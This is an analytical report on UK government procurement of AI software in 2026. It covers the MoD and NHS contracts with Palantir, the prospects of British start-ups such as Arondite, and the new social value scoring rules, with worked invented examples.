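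In November 2026 the Royal Navy agreed a "multi-million pound deal" for Arondite's Cobalt software, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026). Commando units will use it to combine data from their sensors, drones and other equipment. This is the clearest example so far of the ministry buying a young British company's AI for wide use. In December Arondite won a separate research award, in a competition run by Sovereign AI, to support work that RAID leads. RAID does not appear to have announced a contract of its own by early December.

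RAID has also lost the two politicians who launched it. Dan Jarvis had replaced Healey as Defence Secretary by the end of June, and Wes Streeting held the post by December, according to the Cabinet Office. But Healey is now Chancellor, so he may still support RAID from the Treasury.

### The Palantir contracts

The ministry's best-known purchase of AI software was from Palantir, an American company whose products combine and analyse data from many sources. In 2022, under the Conservatives, the MoD gave Palantir an unadvertised three-year contract worth £75.2 million, according to Empty City's *Land and Expand*. In December 2025 the Labour government signed another contract with the company, worth £240.6 million over the three years to March 2029. Palantir will receive about £80 million a year, more than three times RAID's average annual budget.

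The new contract was also a direct award. The ministry announced its intention in the Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), a notice published on 17 December, and signed 13 days later. It relied on two grounds, which Pollard set out in answers quoted in the UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*:

- For technical reasons, only one supplier can provide what the buyer needs, and there are no reasonable alternatives.
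- The contract continues an existing service, and a new supplier's product would be different or incompatible and would cause disproportionate technical difficulties.

The ministry argued that its data systems use an architecture only Palantir can license and fully support. A new supplier would have to rebuild that architecture and get security approval for it again, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff. The change would be expensive, disrupt current operations and make it harder to work with NATO and other allies.

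These problems are real, but the first ground depends heavily on how the ministry describes its need. Only Palantir can support Palantir's architecture, but other companies could at least make an offer if the ministry asked for software that helps commanders combine and analyse data. The second ground exists only because the ministry had already bought a Palantir system, so one direct award can create the justification for the next.

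Neither of these grounds is specific to defence. In January 2026, however, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) cited a different ground, "qualifying defence contract new award rather than modification". This is one of the extra defence grounds, and it lets the ministry sign a new contract where it could have changed an old one. The January notice refers to the December notice for its reasons.

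Pollard defended the contract in the Commons on 10 February (Hansard, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). He said that while preparing the contract, the ministry had negotiated a strategic partnership in which Palantir promised to invest £1.5 billion in the UK. The company would also make London its European defence headquarters and mentor small British defence firms that want to enter the American market.

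Palantir's promise to invest £1.5 billion resembles an offset, and the sum is more than six times the value of the contract. But Palantir might have made some of the investment anyway, and British competitors can't hire the engineers it takes on in London. The January notice requires quarterly reports on whether Palantir keeps its social value commitments, which include creating and retaining jobs, but it does not mention the £1.5 billion.

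MPs from several parties objected. James Cartlidge, the shadow defence secretary, accepted that the ministry often has good reason to use a single supplier, but asked why it had held no competition when British defence companies were struggling for orders. Others asked how the ministry could ever leave Palantir, given that the new contract was worth about three times as much as the old one. Several asked about Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington whose lobbying firm had worked for Palantir. Pollard said Mandelson had no influence on the award, which was the Defence Secretary's decision alone.

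Pollard responded to questions about dependence on Palantir by saying that the ministry's data stays in the UK under the ministry's control and that Palantir can't change the system without the ministry's consent. This protects the data, but it doesn't give the ministry another way to analyse it if Palantir raises its prices or withdraws. Pollard did not describe an exit plan when MPs asked for one.

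In October, documents obtained by Amin and Geoghegan (2026) and reported in *Revealed* showed that Palantir had also advised the ministry on how to buy software. Officials had asked Palantir and five other members of an industry council how to speed up these purchases. Palantir led the review, and the head of its British business presented the results to Pollard in February. By May the ministry had rejected only one of the 35 recommendations and reported "significant progress" on the rest.

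Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption compared this to "asking the fox to design the chicken house". She accepted that the ministry had to buy faster but warned that some of the proposals could favour established suppliers. One would let the MoD expand "proven contracts without new competitions". This would help Palantir, but it would also help British start-ups after a successful trial, when many of them lose to a larger rival. The effect would depend on which contracts the ministry chose to expand, and the biggest ones already belong to established firms.

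The public has not been able to judge the terms of the Palantir contract. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, reported on 12 November that the ministry had neither published it nor explained why not within the 90 days set by the Act. An official blamed an "admin error", and the ministry said a redacted copy would appear "imminently". Amin also cites a Financial Times report that the MoD had spent £186 million on Palantir over a decade on top of its published contracts. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, counts at least £992 million spent or agreed with the company across government, including a large health contract.

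### A proven foreign product or a younger British one

The ministry awarded the Palantir contract under the defence and security rules, which usually let it exclude foreign suppliers. Trade law therefore probably did not prevent it from choosing a British alternative. The main obstacles were the cost of changing systems and the risk of doing so while the forces were using them.

Pollard told MPs that the ministry would work with foreign partners where no British company could do the job, or where the foreign service was "faster, better or cheaper". A new British product will usually fail this test against a foreign one that the forces already use, because the existing product is faster to deploy. To buy British anyway, the ministry would have to accept something slower or worse for a few years in the hope that it would improve. That may be reasonable for planning software at headquarters,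 but it is much harder to justify to soldiers who need the system that month.

The length of the contract matters too. In an invented example, a British firm offers to replace Palantir's software for £50 million a year, against Palantir's £80 million. Rebuilding the system takes a year and costs £100 million, and the ministry has to keep paying Palantir during that year. Over three years, staying with Palantir costs £240 million and switching costs £280 million, but over six years, staying costs £480 million and switching costs £430 million. An official who compares only the next three years will renew the contract each time, even though switching would save £50 million over six years.

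The choice is even harder because it depends partly on what Britain's allies have bought. The December notice mentions compatibility with the Palantir systems of NATO and allied nations. If each ally buys Palantir because the others have it, they may never consider a better product. The June letter to staff contains the same tension, since it calls for both less friction for British SMEs and an approach that matches the allies'.

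Two armed forces can work together without buying from the same company if their systems exchange data in a common format. They can also share a British product. The commandos and Arondite plan to offer Cobalt to Norwegian units for joint testing, and Arondite is opening an office in Oslo. This is a much smaller task than replacing Palantir across the ministry, but it could give Cobalt foreign users, which would make it a safer choice for buyers.

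Better contracts could also make the ministry's next decision easier. CSIS recommends that suppliers of important AI systems deposit their models and data with a neutral third party, in case a supplier fails or refuses access, and provide tools for moving to a competitor. These terms would protect the ministry from British suppliers as well as American ones. Arondite's software could become as hard to remove as an American company's if enough units rely on it.

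The Palantir contract ends on 31 March 2029. Any British company that hopes to replace even part of it will need a paid trial well before then, with real military data and enough time for security approval.

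## The NHS: many separate buyers and one large American contract

The MoD is one buyer, and its ministers answer for the contracts it signs. In February 2026 the NHS in England had 205 trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. Each had its own board, budget and purchasing staff, so a company that sold AI to one trust still had to sell it separately to the other 204.

### Who buys for the health service

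The Department of Health and Social Care sets policy and distributes the money. NHS England runs the service nationally and buys a few systems for the whole country. Ministers are merging NHS England into the department, and MPs were debating a Health Bill for the wider reorganisation in June 2026, according to HTN's *Health Bill in House of Commons draws questions on data privacy, inequalities* (2026). The Bill would give more responsibility to the regional boards (formally integrated care boards), which plan local services and pay trusts to provide them. A company selling to the NHS in 2026 therefore could not be sure who its customer would be in two years.

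Trusts buy most of their own technology. They can run a competition alone or with neighbouring trusts, or order through a framework. Several organisations run frameworks for the NHS, including NHS Supply Chain and NHS Shared Business Services. A place on one framework is of little use to a supplier if the local hospital prefers another.

The Treasury sets the health department's budget and can attach conditions to the money. But each trust's board is responsible for its own spending and its patients' safety, and the June guidance on national security does not bind it. Even NHS England struggles to make trusts comply. In October 2025 it told all trusts and regional boards to join its national data platform. Leeds Teaching Hospitals replied that it would keep using its own products for planning discharges and coordinating outpatient care, according to Digital Health's *NHSE planning guidance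 on FDP ‘at odds’ with existing policy*. In January a health minister, Zubir Ahmed, told MPs that the platform "has not been formally mandated" (Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2026)). NHS England was offering Leeds the software for free, so a Treasury minister who wants the trust to pay for a start-up's software has even less leverage.

Health policy is also devolved, so the health department's instructions apply only in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, and Scottish public bodies mostly follow separate procurement law. Even a company that had sold to every trust in England would need to win separate contracts in Scotland.

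### From one hospital's pilot to national use

An imaginary company in Newcastle makes software that checks chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. A radiologist at the local hospital likes it, and the trust agrees to a £60,000 pilot, which is small enough to buy without a competition.

Software that helps to diagnose illness is legally a medical device, so its maker must show that it meets the safety rules and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent body must check the evidence before registration. Software for planning staff rotas does not have to go through this process.

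The trust has to assess the risks to patients' privacy and set out in a contract what the company may do with their data. It also checks the product against a national list of digital standards, which covers clinical safety, data protection, cyber security, usability and whether the software can exchange data with other systems. Making that exchange work can be expensive, because hospitals use different record systems and the company may have to build a new connection for each.

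The pilot goes well, and the company approaches a hospital in Exeter. Exeter's radiologists want to know whether the software finds cancers earlier with their scanners and their patients, and whether it raises so many false alarms that it adds to their work. A pilot at one hospital can rarely show either. The company could run a larger study, or seek an assessment from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology. NHS bodies must fund the medicines that NICE recommends in its formal appraisals, but they have not usually had to fund the software it recommends.

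Exeter then has to pay for a permanent service out of its running budget, whereas Newcastle paid for its pilot from an innovation fund. If the software costs £120,000 a year and saves £200,000 worth of radiologists' time, it is good value, but the hospital still employs the same radiologists and has £120,000 less to spend. The hospital gains financially only if it uses the spare hours for work it would otherwise have paid extra for.

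After all this, Exeter may still have to hold a competition, and so may every hospital after it. If each sale takes nine months and the company can handle ten at once, it will need nine years to reach 120 hospitals.

Faster procurement would shorten some of this journey.

| Obstacle | Would faster procurement remove it? |
|---|---|
| Long forms, financial tests and slow tenders | Mostly |
| A separate competition at each trust | Only if trusts share a framework or a national contract |
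| Approval as a medical device | No |
| Clinical evidence | No, though a paid trial can help to produce it |
| Data protection and digital standards | No, though trusts could share some checks |
| Money in the running budget | No |
| Connecting the software and training staff | No |

The obstacles in the lower rows exist for good reasons. A hospital should not rush to buy a cancer detector just because its makers are British. Winners of the Sovereign AI scheme's NHS challenge will also face most of these obstacles.

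### Sharing checks and paying for results

The government's health plan of July 2025 promised "innovator passports". Once one NHS organisation has properly assessed a product, others are supposed to accept the result. A year later Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, told peers that trusts were still repeating one another's assessments, so the passports had evidently made little difference.

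Passports can replace only the checks that give the same result at every hospital. If the Newcastle company encrypts its data properly, Exeter can rely on Newcastle's check. But Newcastle can't check whether the software will work with Exeter's record system, and NHS safety standards require each hospital to assess the risks of its own installation. Even with a perfect passport, the company would have some work to do at every site, and the problem of who pays would remain.

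The health department has also been promoting value-based purchasing, in which a trust judges a product by its costs and results over the whole course of treatment rather than by its price alone. If one X-ray tool costs £100,000 and another costs £140,000 but saves £70,000 by preventing needless scans, the second is £30,000 cheaper overall. The department tried the method with a group of trusts in 2025 and planned to extend it in 2026. It is not clear how many trusts used it by the end of that year.

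Value-based purchasing should help young companies with better products, but it may help established companies more because they have years of results to show. Neither reform favours British suppliers, so an American company with a passport could expand from Newcastle to Exeter as quickly as a British one.

### What NHS England bought from Palantir

A company does not have to sell to each trust separately if NHS England buys its product for all of them. Palantir did this with the Federated Data Platform, winning the contract from NHS England in November 2023, under the Conservatives.

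Hospitals keep their records in many separate systems. To schedule an operation, staff may have to check one system for what the patient needs and another for a free theatre. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that the platform sits on top of these systems and shows their data in one place. Each trust has its own version and controls the data in it. NHS England runs a national version, which receives local data without names or NHS numbers. Trusts use the platform to manage waiting lists, fill operating theatres and plan discharges, and they can add AI tools to it.

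Most reports put the contract at £330 million over seven years. The official award notice, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023), gives a value of £182,242,760 before VAT. It says the total could rise to a forecast £330 million because NHS England pays for the service as it uses it, and that neither sum is a commitment. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP and one of the contract's main critics, has put it at nearly £500 million (Hansard (2026)). The trade magazine HSJ calls the platform a £1 billion project, which presumably includes much besides Palantir's contract. The best single figure is up to £330 million for Palantir and its partners, or about £47 million a year, which is less than the MoD's newer contract is worth annually.

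NHS England committed to only three years. It could then extend the contract by two years, and twice more by a year, up to March 2031. NHS England's *Contract explainer* gives March 2027 as the end of the first term, while the notice on the government's Contracts Finder site gives 15 February 2027. Politicians and campaigners usually call this date the break clause, although NHS England could end the contract then by not extending it.

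Unlike the MoD, NHS England held a competition. It received seven tenders and gave 60% of the marks for quality, 30% for price and 10% for social value. The GPA covered the purchase, so NHS England could not have preferred a British bidder. Palantir beat at least two other American companies, Oracle and IBM, according to Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023). NHS England also bought the whole platform under a single contract, which ruled out any company that could supply only part of it.

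The contract formally went to Palantir Technologies UK, a company registered in London. It counts as a UK supplier under the Act's definition and would also pass the test of having worked in Britain for a year, so a policy that used either definition would not exclude Palantir.

### How many hospitals use it

At the end of January 2026, 167 of the 205 trusts had signed up and 110 were using the platform or setting it up, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts* (2026). By June, 139 trusts, about two-thirds of the total, were live (NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026)).

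A trust that is live on the platform may not use it much. An undated HSJ report says that at most 16 trusts were using all of the platform's core parts, from which NHS England expects the greatest benefit. In November 2026 the campaign group Good Law Project reported that replies to freedom of information requests showed that 29 trusts "supposedly benefiting" from the system had not used it at all (Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026)).

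This is a decent record for a public IT project in its third year, but trusts had strong encouragement to join. NHS England pays for the licences and support, so a British company with a rival product has to persuade a trust to spend its own money on something it could get for free. NHS England has unintentionally made the English market harder for any start-up whose product overlaps with Palantir's.

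The platform could also help start-ups. NHS England has set up a "Solution Exchange" where other suppliers can offer applications that run on the platform. The Newcastle company might reach dozens of hospitals through one connection, rather than building a separate one for each. But it would depend on Palantir's software and might have to rebuild its product if the NHS changed supplier.

### The objections and the defence

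Two parliamentary committees recommended in 2026 that the NHS stop using Palantir's platform. In June the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the state's growing reliance on Palantir an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to Doctors' Association UK's *MPs' warning over Palantir's NHS contract welcomed* (2026). It wanted the government to let the NHS contract lapse in 2027 and either build a replacement or find another supplier. It also saw "a clear mismatch with UK values" in Palantir's work for the American military and immigration services and in the politics of its co-founder Peter Thiel (Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS*). In July the Health and Social Care Committee also recommended dropping the platform. It doubted that the platform was effective and pointed to alternatives, according to Health Tech World's *MPs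 urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026).

The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, has called on its members to limit their engagement with the platform, according to the campaign group Foxglove. About 60,000 more people opted out of sharing their health data in four months, and James Frith, who had replaced Gill as health innovation minister, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was driving the increase (Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). These opt-outs harm medical research because researchers lose those patients' records, which better software would not bring back.

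NHS England defends the contract on the grounds that Palantir won a fair competition and has very limited rights over the data. Palantir may process the data only on the NHS's instructions. It can't sell the data or train AI models on it, and the data stays in Britain. In July 2025 the government's major projects authority rated the programme green, a rating only 14% of major projects received. The Guardian's *MP rejects Palantir’s claims that criticism of NHS England deal* (2026) reported that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, urged ministers not to give in to "ideologically motivated campaigners". Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, rejected that description and said it was right for the government to take advice on ending the contract.

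The two sides also dispute whether the platform works. The government told Parliament in June that it had helped more than 100,000 additional patients to have procedures since March 2024 (UK Parliament (2026)). Foxglove's analysis found that a third of the trusts using Palantir's tools were doing fewer operations than before they started. Hiring and strikes also affect how many operations a hospital does, so neither figure is good evidence of the platform's effect without a comparison with similar trusts that don't use it. According to Good Law Project, the Office for Statistics Regulation has criticised one of the claimed benefits as misleading, but Frith still repeated the claim to MPs in November.

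An independent review led by Imperial College London might settle the matter, but its final report is due in 2029, well after the NHS has to decide what to buy next.

### What Vallance told MPs and what ministers decided

Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, appeared before Onwurah's committee on 17 March 2026, the day of the Mais Lecture. According to the parliamentary transcript, he argued that a contract attracts far more private investment than a grant. He said Britain had become good at starting companies but was losing them when they should be growing. He told MPs that a standard procurement system could not buy innovation, and that the state had to accept "some of the things you procure are not going to work". He mentioned the team that Livermore had just described to the Guardian, and named the health department and the MoD as the places where ministers would "really go for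 it".

Wrigley asked whether the government could use a break point in the Palantir contract in 2027 to rebuild the platform with British technology. Vallance said that the contract belonged to another department and that he did not know the details. Onwurah said the digital minister had told the committee that Vallance's department approved all IT contracts above £8 million. Vallance was unaware of this and offered to write to the committee.

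He was probably right not to make promises about another minister's contract. But the exchange shows how little a science minister could do about an existing NHS contract, even though health was one of the two areas he had chosen. He did warn MPs that changing the whole system would not be quick. His examples of buying differently were a quantum computer and a fusion plant. The NHS already had a supplier, whereas the state can design both of those purchases from scratch.

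By June the health department was reviewing the contract. It had until December to tell Palantir if it was not extending, and on 16 November Frith announced that Palantir would stay for two more years. A competition for a new contract will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". He wants the next platform to use open standards and leave more room for British technology. Companies from outside the UK will be able to bid, but he did not say whether Palantir could.

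The review had concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). That is surely true of any system in 139 trusts, but Hegarty (2026), in Foxglove's *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, points out that nobody had to replace it so quickly. If the NHS ends the contract, Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support while the service moves elsewhere. Ministers could have let the contract lapse in early 2027 and kept the platform running until early 2029, which is when they now plan to end it.

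The two routes would have taken about the same time, but a company on its way out has little reason to improve its product, which is an argument for extending. However, a company can also use a two-year extension to make itself harder to remove. On the morning of the announcement, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs to explain how the company would use the two years to improve its chances of winning later contracts, according to *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026). David Nicholl, a doctor who leads the Doctors' Association UK's work on the platform, called the decision "a missed opportunity", while Palantir called it good news for patients.

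### What it would take to replace Palantir

Switching costs are what a customer pays to change supplier, on top of the price of the new product. In 2023 NHS England paid Palantir just under £25 million for a one-year contract to help it move from an earlier Palantir system, built for the pandemic, to a new platform from whichever supplier won the contract (UKAuthority's *NHS England awards new contract to Palantir*). Palantir won, so the NHS had paid for help moving from one Palantir system to another.

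Switching to a different company would take a lot more work, because the NHS would have to connect the new platform to each hospital's records, rebuild the applications that staff use, check them again for safety, retrain people and run both systems side by side for a while. NHS England owns the material it commissioned, including the common data model, a standard description of how health data fits together. Wrigley therefore went too far in telling Vallance that the government would own nothing at the end of the contract. A new supplier could start from the material NHS England owns, but Palantir owns Foundry, the underlying product, so anything that works only on Foundry would need rebuilding.

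NHS England says it avoided being locked in by signing for a short first term, keeping the right to export its data, and training its own staff. These sensible precautions should make leaving cheaper, but the November decision shows that leaving is still not easy, and it gets harder with every trust that joins. The national plan still expected all trusts and regional boards to be using the platform by 2028/29, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). Unless ministers change that, the last hospitals will be learning to use Palantir's software in the year the NHS is due to stop using it. A coalition of campaign groups wants trusts to stop expanding their use now and the government to write an exit plan before it picks a new supplier (Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026)). The demand for an exit plan, at least, seems reasonable.

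The timetable is also very tight. If the competition starts on 1 July 2027 and takes exactly 18 months, the NHS will have a winner at the end of 2028 and three months to move every hospital before Palantir's contract ends. If it starts in October, the contract will end before there is a winner. Ministers would then have to use one or both of the remaining one-year extensions, or the 24 months of exit support. Both extensions, or the full exit support, would keep Palantir in the NHS until March 2031, when the original seven years would have ended.

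A British company can't count on any legal preference in that competition, because the GPA will almost certainly cover it, as it covered the 2023 purchase. The NHS also can't easily exclude Palantir. Procurement law lets a buyer exclude a supplier on listed grounds, which include serious misconduct and threats to national security but not a founder's political opinions.

A bidder will need experience of running secure systems for hundreds of organisations, engineers to install them and enough money to last through an 18-month competition that it may lose. Few young companies have all three. Palantir relied on partners including Accenture and PwC, and a British firm would probably need similar help.

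The NHS could make this easier by dividing the contract. One supplier might store and connect the data while others provided the tools for theatres, discharges or waiting lists, with open standards allowing the parts to work together. A company of 50 people could bid to supply one of the tools. The NHS would then have to manage several suppliers and settle arguments about whose software had failed, a serious burden for an organisation in the middle of a merger. But it could replace any one part, whoever supplied it, without replacing the rest.

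The NHS and MoD contracts with Palantir are both now due to end in March 2029. British companies will be able to compete for two very large customers at once, though few are likely to be big enough to take on both. Officials will write the NHS requirement in 2027, and a company that wants to influence it needs a product working in several hospitals by then.

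## Scoring bids on British jobs and skills

The competition for the NHS's next data platform will probably give social value, such as local jobs, more weight than the last one did. For central government contracts worth £5 million or more, the minimum weight for social value rises from 10% to 20% of the marks on 1 January 2027, and bidders will earn those social value marks only for their plans for jobs and skills.

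Social value scoring favours bidders who will do the work in Britain but, unlike the national security exemption, excludes nobody. A company with foreign owners can earn full marks.

### How assessors award the marks

In September 2020, the Cabinet Office first told departments how to score social value. The current rules are in its *Taking account of social value in the award of central government contracts* (2025), known as PPN 002. They give social value at least 10% of the score in every covered procurement.

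Under the Cabinet Office's *PPN 002 Guide to using the social value model* (2025), officials choose an outcome, such as fair work, from a standard list and publish the criteria with the tender. Each bidder describes what it will do and how. Assessors mark this plan as they would any other answer about quality.

Bidders also state numbers, such as how many apprentices they will train, and the winner's numbers go into the contract. But assessors do not score the numbers, so a good plan for two apprentices can in principle score as high as a good plan for fifty. This gives small firms some protection, although a large supplier is more likely to already have a training scheme and staff who can describe it in a bid.

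The promised benefits have to go beyond the service itself. If a department hires an AI company to help unemployed people find work, the company can earn social value marks for how it recruits and trains its own staff on the contract, but not for the jobs those people find. Bidders earn no marks for general statements about corporate responsibility.

### What changes in January 2027

The Cabinet Office's *The Social Value Model* (2026), or PPN 026, sets out the new rules. They apply to any purchase whose tender notice appears on or after 1 January 2027, though departments may adopt them earlier.

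| Contract value, including VAT | Minimum weight under PPN 002 | Minimum weight under PPN 026 |
|---|---|---|
| £135,018 to just under £1 million | 10% | None |
| £1 million to just under £5 million | 10% | 10% |
| £5 million or more | 10% | 20% |

The length of a contract can therefore determine how much weight social value gets. If a service costs £1.1 million a year, a four-year contract is worth £4.4 million and needs a 10% weight for social value, but a five-year contract is worth £5.5 million and needs 20%.

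PPN 026 also cuts the eight outcomes on the old list to two, good jobs and skills. Under good jobs, buyers can reward bidders for creating or keeping jobs, for fair working conditions and for fair pay. Under skills, they can reward training, helping staff move into better-paid work, and preparing people for future vacancies. The Cabinet Office wants particular attention given to young people who are not in work or education, care leavers, and people with disabilities or long-term illnesses. One of its examples is 45 days of work experience.

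The environment is no longer on the list. The civil service union Prospect welcomed the changes, while green groups objected that environmental protection and job creation support each other (Markson, *Ministers announce changes to public procurement spending rules*, 2026). Social Enterprise UK, which represents businesses with social aims, told Civil Society that many of its members were disappointed by the narrower definition (*‘Inherent social value’ of charities noted in government procurement guidance*, 2026).

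### An example at 10% and at 20%

Suppose a department wants an AI system to sort letters from the public and expects to pay £6 million. Bidder A is a start-up in Leeds with 30 staff. Bidder B is the British subsidiary of an American group and employs 4,000 people in the UK. Assessors give each bid two scores out of 100, one for its core offer (price and quality together) and one for social value.

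| | Core offer | Social value | Total at a 10% weight | Total at a 20% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 80 | 40 | 72 + 4 = 76 | 64 + 8 = 72 |
| Bidder B | 75 | 80 | 67.5 + 8 = 75.5 | 60 + 16 = 76 |

With the same two bids, the start-up wins narrowly when social value is weighted at 10% and loses clearly at 20%. The result flips once the weight passes about 11%. Bidder B's 40-point lead on social value can make up for a core offer that is about 4 points worse at a 10% weight, and 10 points worse at 20%.

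The social value scores are plausible for an AI contract. The start-up needs perhaps three more people, all experienced engineers. It pays them well, but it has no apprentices and nobody free to supervise a teenager on work experience. The American group can extend a programme it already runs in several cities. Its profits may go abroad and its model may come from California, but the criteria do not cover either.

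PPN 026 defines social value by how a supplier will provide "good British jobs, skills and opportunities in every postcode". The word "British" describes the jobs, and none of the six criteria mentions who owns the supplier or where it has its headquarters. In the Cabinet Office press release announcing the change, *Government orders that public spending must back British jobs and skills*, ministers said they wanted spending to help communities "whether from UK or international providers". The suppliers quoted in support include Serco, which employs over 30,000 people in Britain, and the British head of Sopra Steria, a French technology group, but no AI start-ups.

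Officials could help bidder A by choosing different criteria. The jobs criterion includes work in "innovative, high-growth sectors", which fits an AI start-up well. Fair pay would also suit bidder A, but it might not separate the bids, because bidder A and its rivals all pay their engineers well. The Cabinet Office tells buyers to find out whether small firms are likely to bid before choosing the criteria.

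A start-up might also benefit as a subcontractor. Civil Society reports that the Cabinet Office's detailed guidance of late October lets buyers give credit to bidders that bring more SMEs and scale-ups into the supply chain. Bidder B could earn marks by paying the Leeds company to supply part of the system. The start-up would get revenue and experience, but it would depend on the larger company for access to the customer.

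### Which buyers have to follow it

Like the June note on national security, PPN 026 applies to central government departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies. These include the health department and NHS England, so whichever of them buys the next data platform should use the 20% weight. If Palantir bids, it will be able to earn marks for jobs and training in Britain.

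NHS trusts may adopt the new model but do not have to. They have their own requirement, which NHS LPP's *Responsible and sustainable supply* sets out for companies that want to sell through its purchasing frameworks. Since April 2022, NHS buyers have had to give at least 10% of the marks for net zero and social value, and NHS England's *2027 NHS carbon reduction plan requirements* keeps that minimum. In 2027, a company might therefore write about apprentices for 20% of the marks in a bid to the health department, and about both apprentices and carbon for only 10% in a bid to a hospital.

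Ministers may try to get the trusts to follow the same approach. Haigh told the two committee chairs in August that she would revise the National Procurement Policy Statement, which sets the government's priorities for public buyers, to reinforce the approach across the wider public sector. Trusts must have regard to the statement, but this is a weaker duty than having to apply a fixed percentage.

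The MoD's position is less clear. PPN 002 expressly excludes its defence and security contracts. Georgia Gould, answering for the Cabinet Office, confirmed to an MP in April 2025 that the earlier rules did too (Parallel Parliament). PPN 026 does not repeat the exclusion, so as worded it applies to the MoD's military purchases as well as its ordinary ones, provided they are covered procurements.

The MoD has also been working on its own model. Pollard, the defence procurement minister, said in November 2025 that the ministry would introduce it in 2026-27 to encourage industry to support growth and the aims of the defence industrial strategy (Parallel Parliament). If it does, bidders may face different criteria for a drone than for payroll software.

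The weight matters only when suppliers compete for a contract. It would have made no difference to Palantir's latest defence contract, which was a direct award. It also will not apply to contracts under the national security exemption.

### What counts as local

The Cabinet Office had consulted on an earlier version of these ideas between June and September 2025, under Keir Starmer. It received 811 responses to its survey and summarised them in March 2026 in *Public Procurement*. Asked whether buyers should be able to define the area where a supplier must deliver social value, 72% of those who answered this question agreed and 14% disagreed.

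Respondents were less sure how to define "local", and their main concern was that the definition should be fair, proportionate and "legally robust". Many warned that buyers could accidentally discriminate against suppliers from elsewhere, particularly small firms that work across several regions. Some feared that the policy would increase regional inequality.

The problem is especially awkward for software, because the people who build it are often far from the people who use it. If a department buys an AI tool for an office in Blackpool and rewards bidders for creating jobs in Lancashire, a Bristol start-up gets no marks for employing engineers in Bristol. An American company with no staff in Lancashire also starts with no marks, but it can more easily afford to open a training centre there. The start-up, presumably the kind of firm ministers wanted to help, could therefore score lower because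 its jobs are in another part of Britain.

Foreign companies without British staff face a bigger obstacle. An AI company bidding from Boston may have the same legal right to compete as bidder B, but it would struggle to offer work placements in Leeds. The Cabinet Office says the duty not to discriminate against treaty state suppliers also covers indirect discrimination, such as a criterion that creates a particular barrier for them.

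In Pinsent Masons' *UK looks to government procurement to bolster local jobs and skills* (2026), the procurement lawyer Totis Kotsonis said that buyers should consider whether meeting the criteria from abroad is a disproportionate burden. The risk of a legal challenge presumably grows with the weight given to the criteria, since a foreign bidder can more easily show that it lost the contract because of them if they carry 20% of the marks. The companies most likely to lose marks are small foreign ones with no office in Britain, even though Reeves had complained about "global incumbents", most of which have British offices.

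### The ministers' case and the cost

Haigh argued for the change by saying the old scoring had become "a tick box exercise" that did little for the places where people live. Mark Ferguson, a Cabinet Office minister, said companies that benefit from public money have "a responsibility to give back". Healey, the Chancellor, wanted the government to back British "not just if possible but by design". Their remarks, all in the August press release, are mainly about young people, wages and neglected towns. These are good reasons to reward apprenticeships, but have little to do with whether Britain has its own AI companies.

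The relief for smaller contracts is more useful to start-ups. A company bidding for an £800,000 contract in 2027 will usually not need to write a social value plan. Ministers said that smaller and innovative businesses were often locked out by "layers of red tape" which larger organisations know how to handle. Craig Beaumont of the Federation of Small Businesses expected the change to help many more small firms win contracts, because they often do good in their communities but struggle to prove it on a form.

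In its consultation, the Cabinet Office had proposed a minimum of 10% for jobs and skills in contracts over £5 million, and 57% of respondents thought this would help. But many of these supporters did not want a higher figure. A recurring concern was that anything above 10% could distort competition and favour large organisations with more resources for social value. Less than five months after the Cabinet Office published that concern, Burnham's government chose 20%. The ministers quoted in the press release did not respond to the concern.

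In *Five ways departments can help deliver Andy Burnham’s procurement agenda*, Paxton of the Institute for Government welcomes the shorter list of criteria and the relief below £1 million. He accepts that procurement can achieve some aims, such as supporting local jobs, that are hard to achieve in other ways. But he worries that when social value decides who wins, the government may get less of what it set out to buy for its money, and that the 20% weight makes this more likely.

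In a second invented example, two companies offer software of equal quality, and each earns 70% of the quality marks. One charges £5 million and scores 40 out of 100 on social value. The other charges £6 million and scores 80. The buyer gives the cheaper bid all 30 marks for price and the more expensive one 25. If social value counts for 10% of the marks and quality for 60%, the cheaper bid wins by 76 to 75. If social value counts for 20% and quality for 50%, the more expensive bid wins by 76 to 73, and the department pays £1 million more for a better plan on jobs and training.

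The result also depends on the scoring method. Official guidance recommends dividing the price by the quality score, and social value then counts for 20% of the quality score only. The cheaper bid scores 64 for quality and costs about £78,000 a point, while the more expensive bid scores 72 and costs about £83,000 a point, so the cheaper bid wins. A department can do a lot to limit what it pays for social value by choosing this method.

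A buyer has less freedom over the weight. Under PPN 002, a buyer can use a lower weight if the standard one would seriously reduce competition. PPN 026 apparently has no such option, which Kotsonis, quoted by Pinsent Masons, finds "somewhat unsatisfactory", particularly when the weight is 20%. He thinks a buyer could arguably rely on case law to justify departing from the set weight. It may help a little that the Cabinet Office says departments "should" apply the new weights, whereas PPN 002 uses "must".

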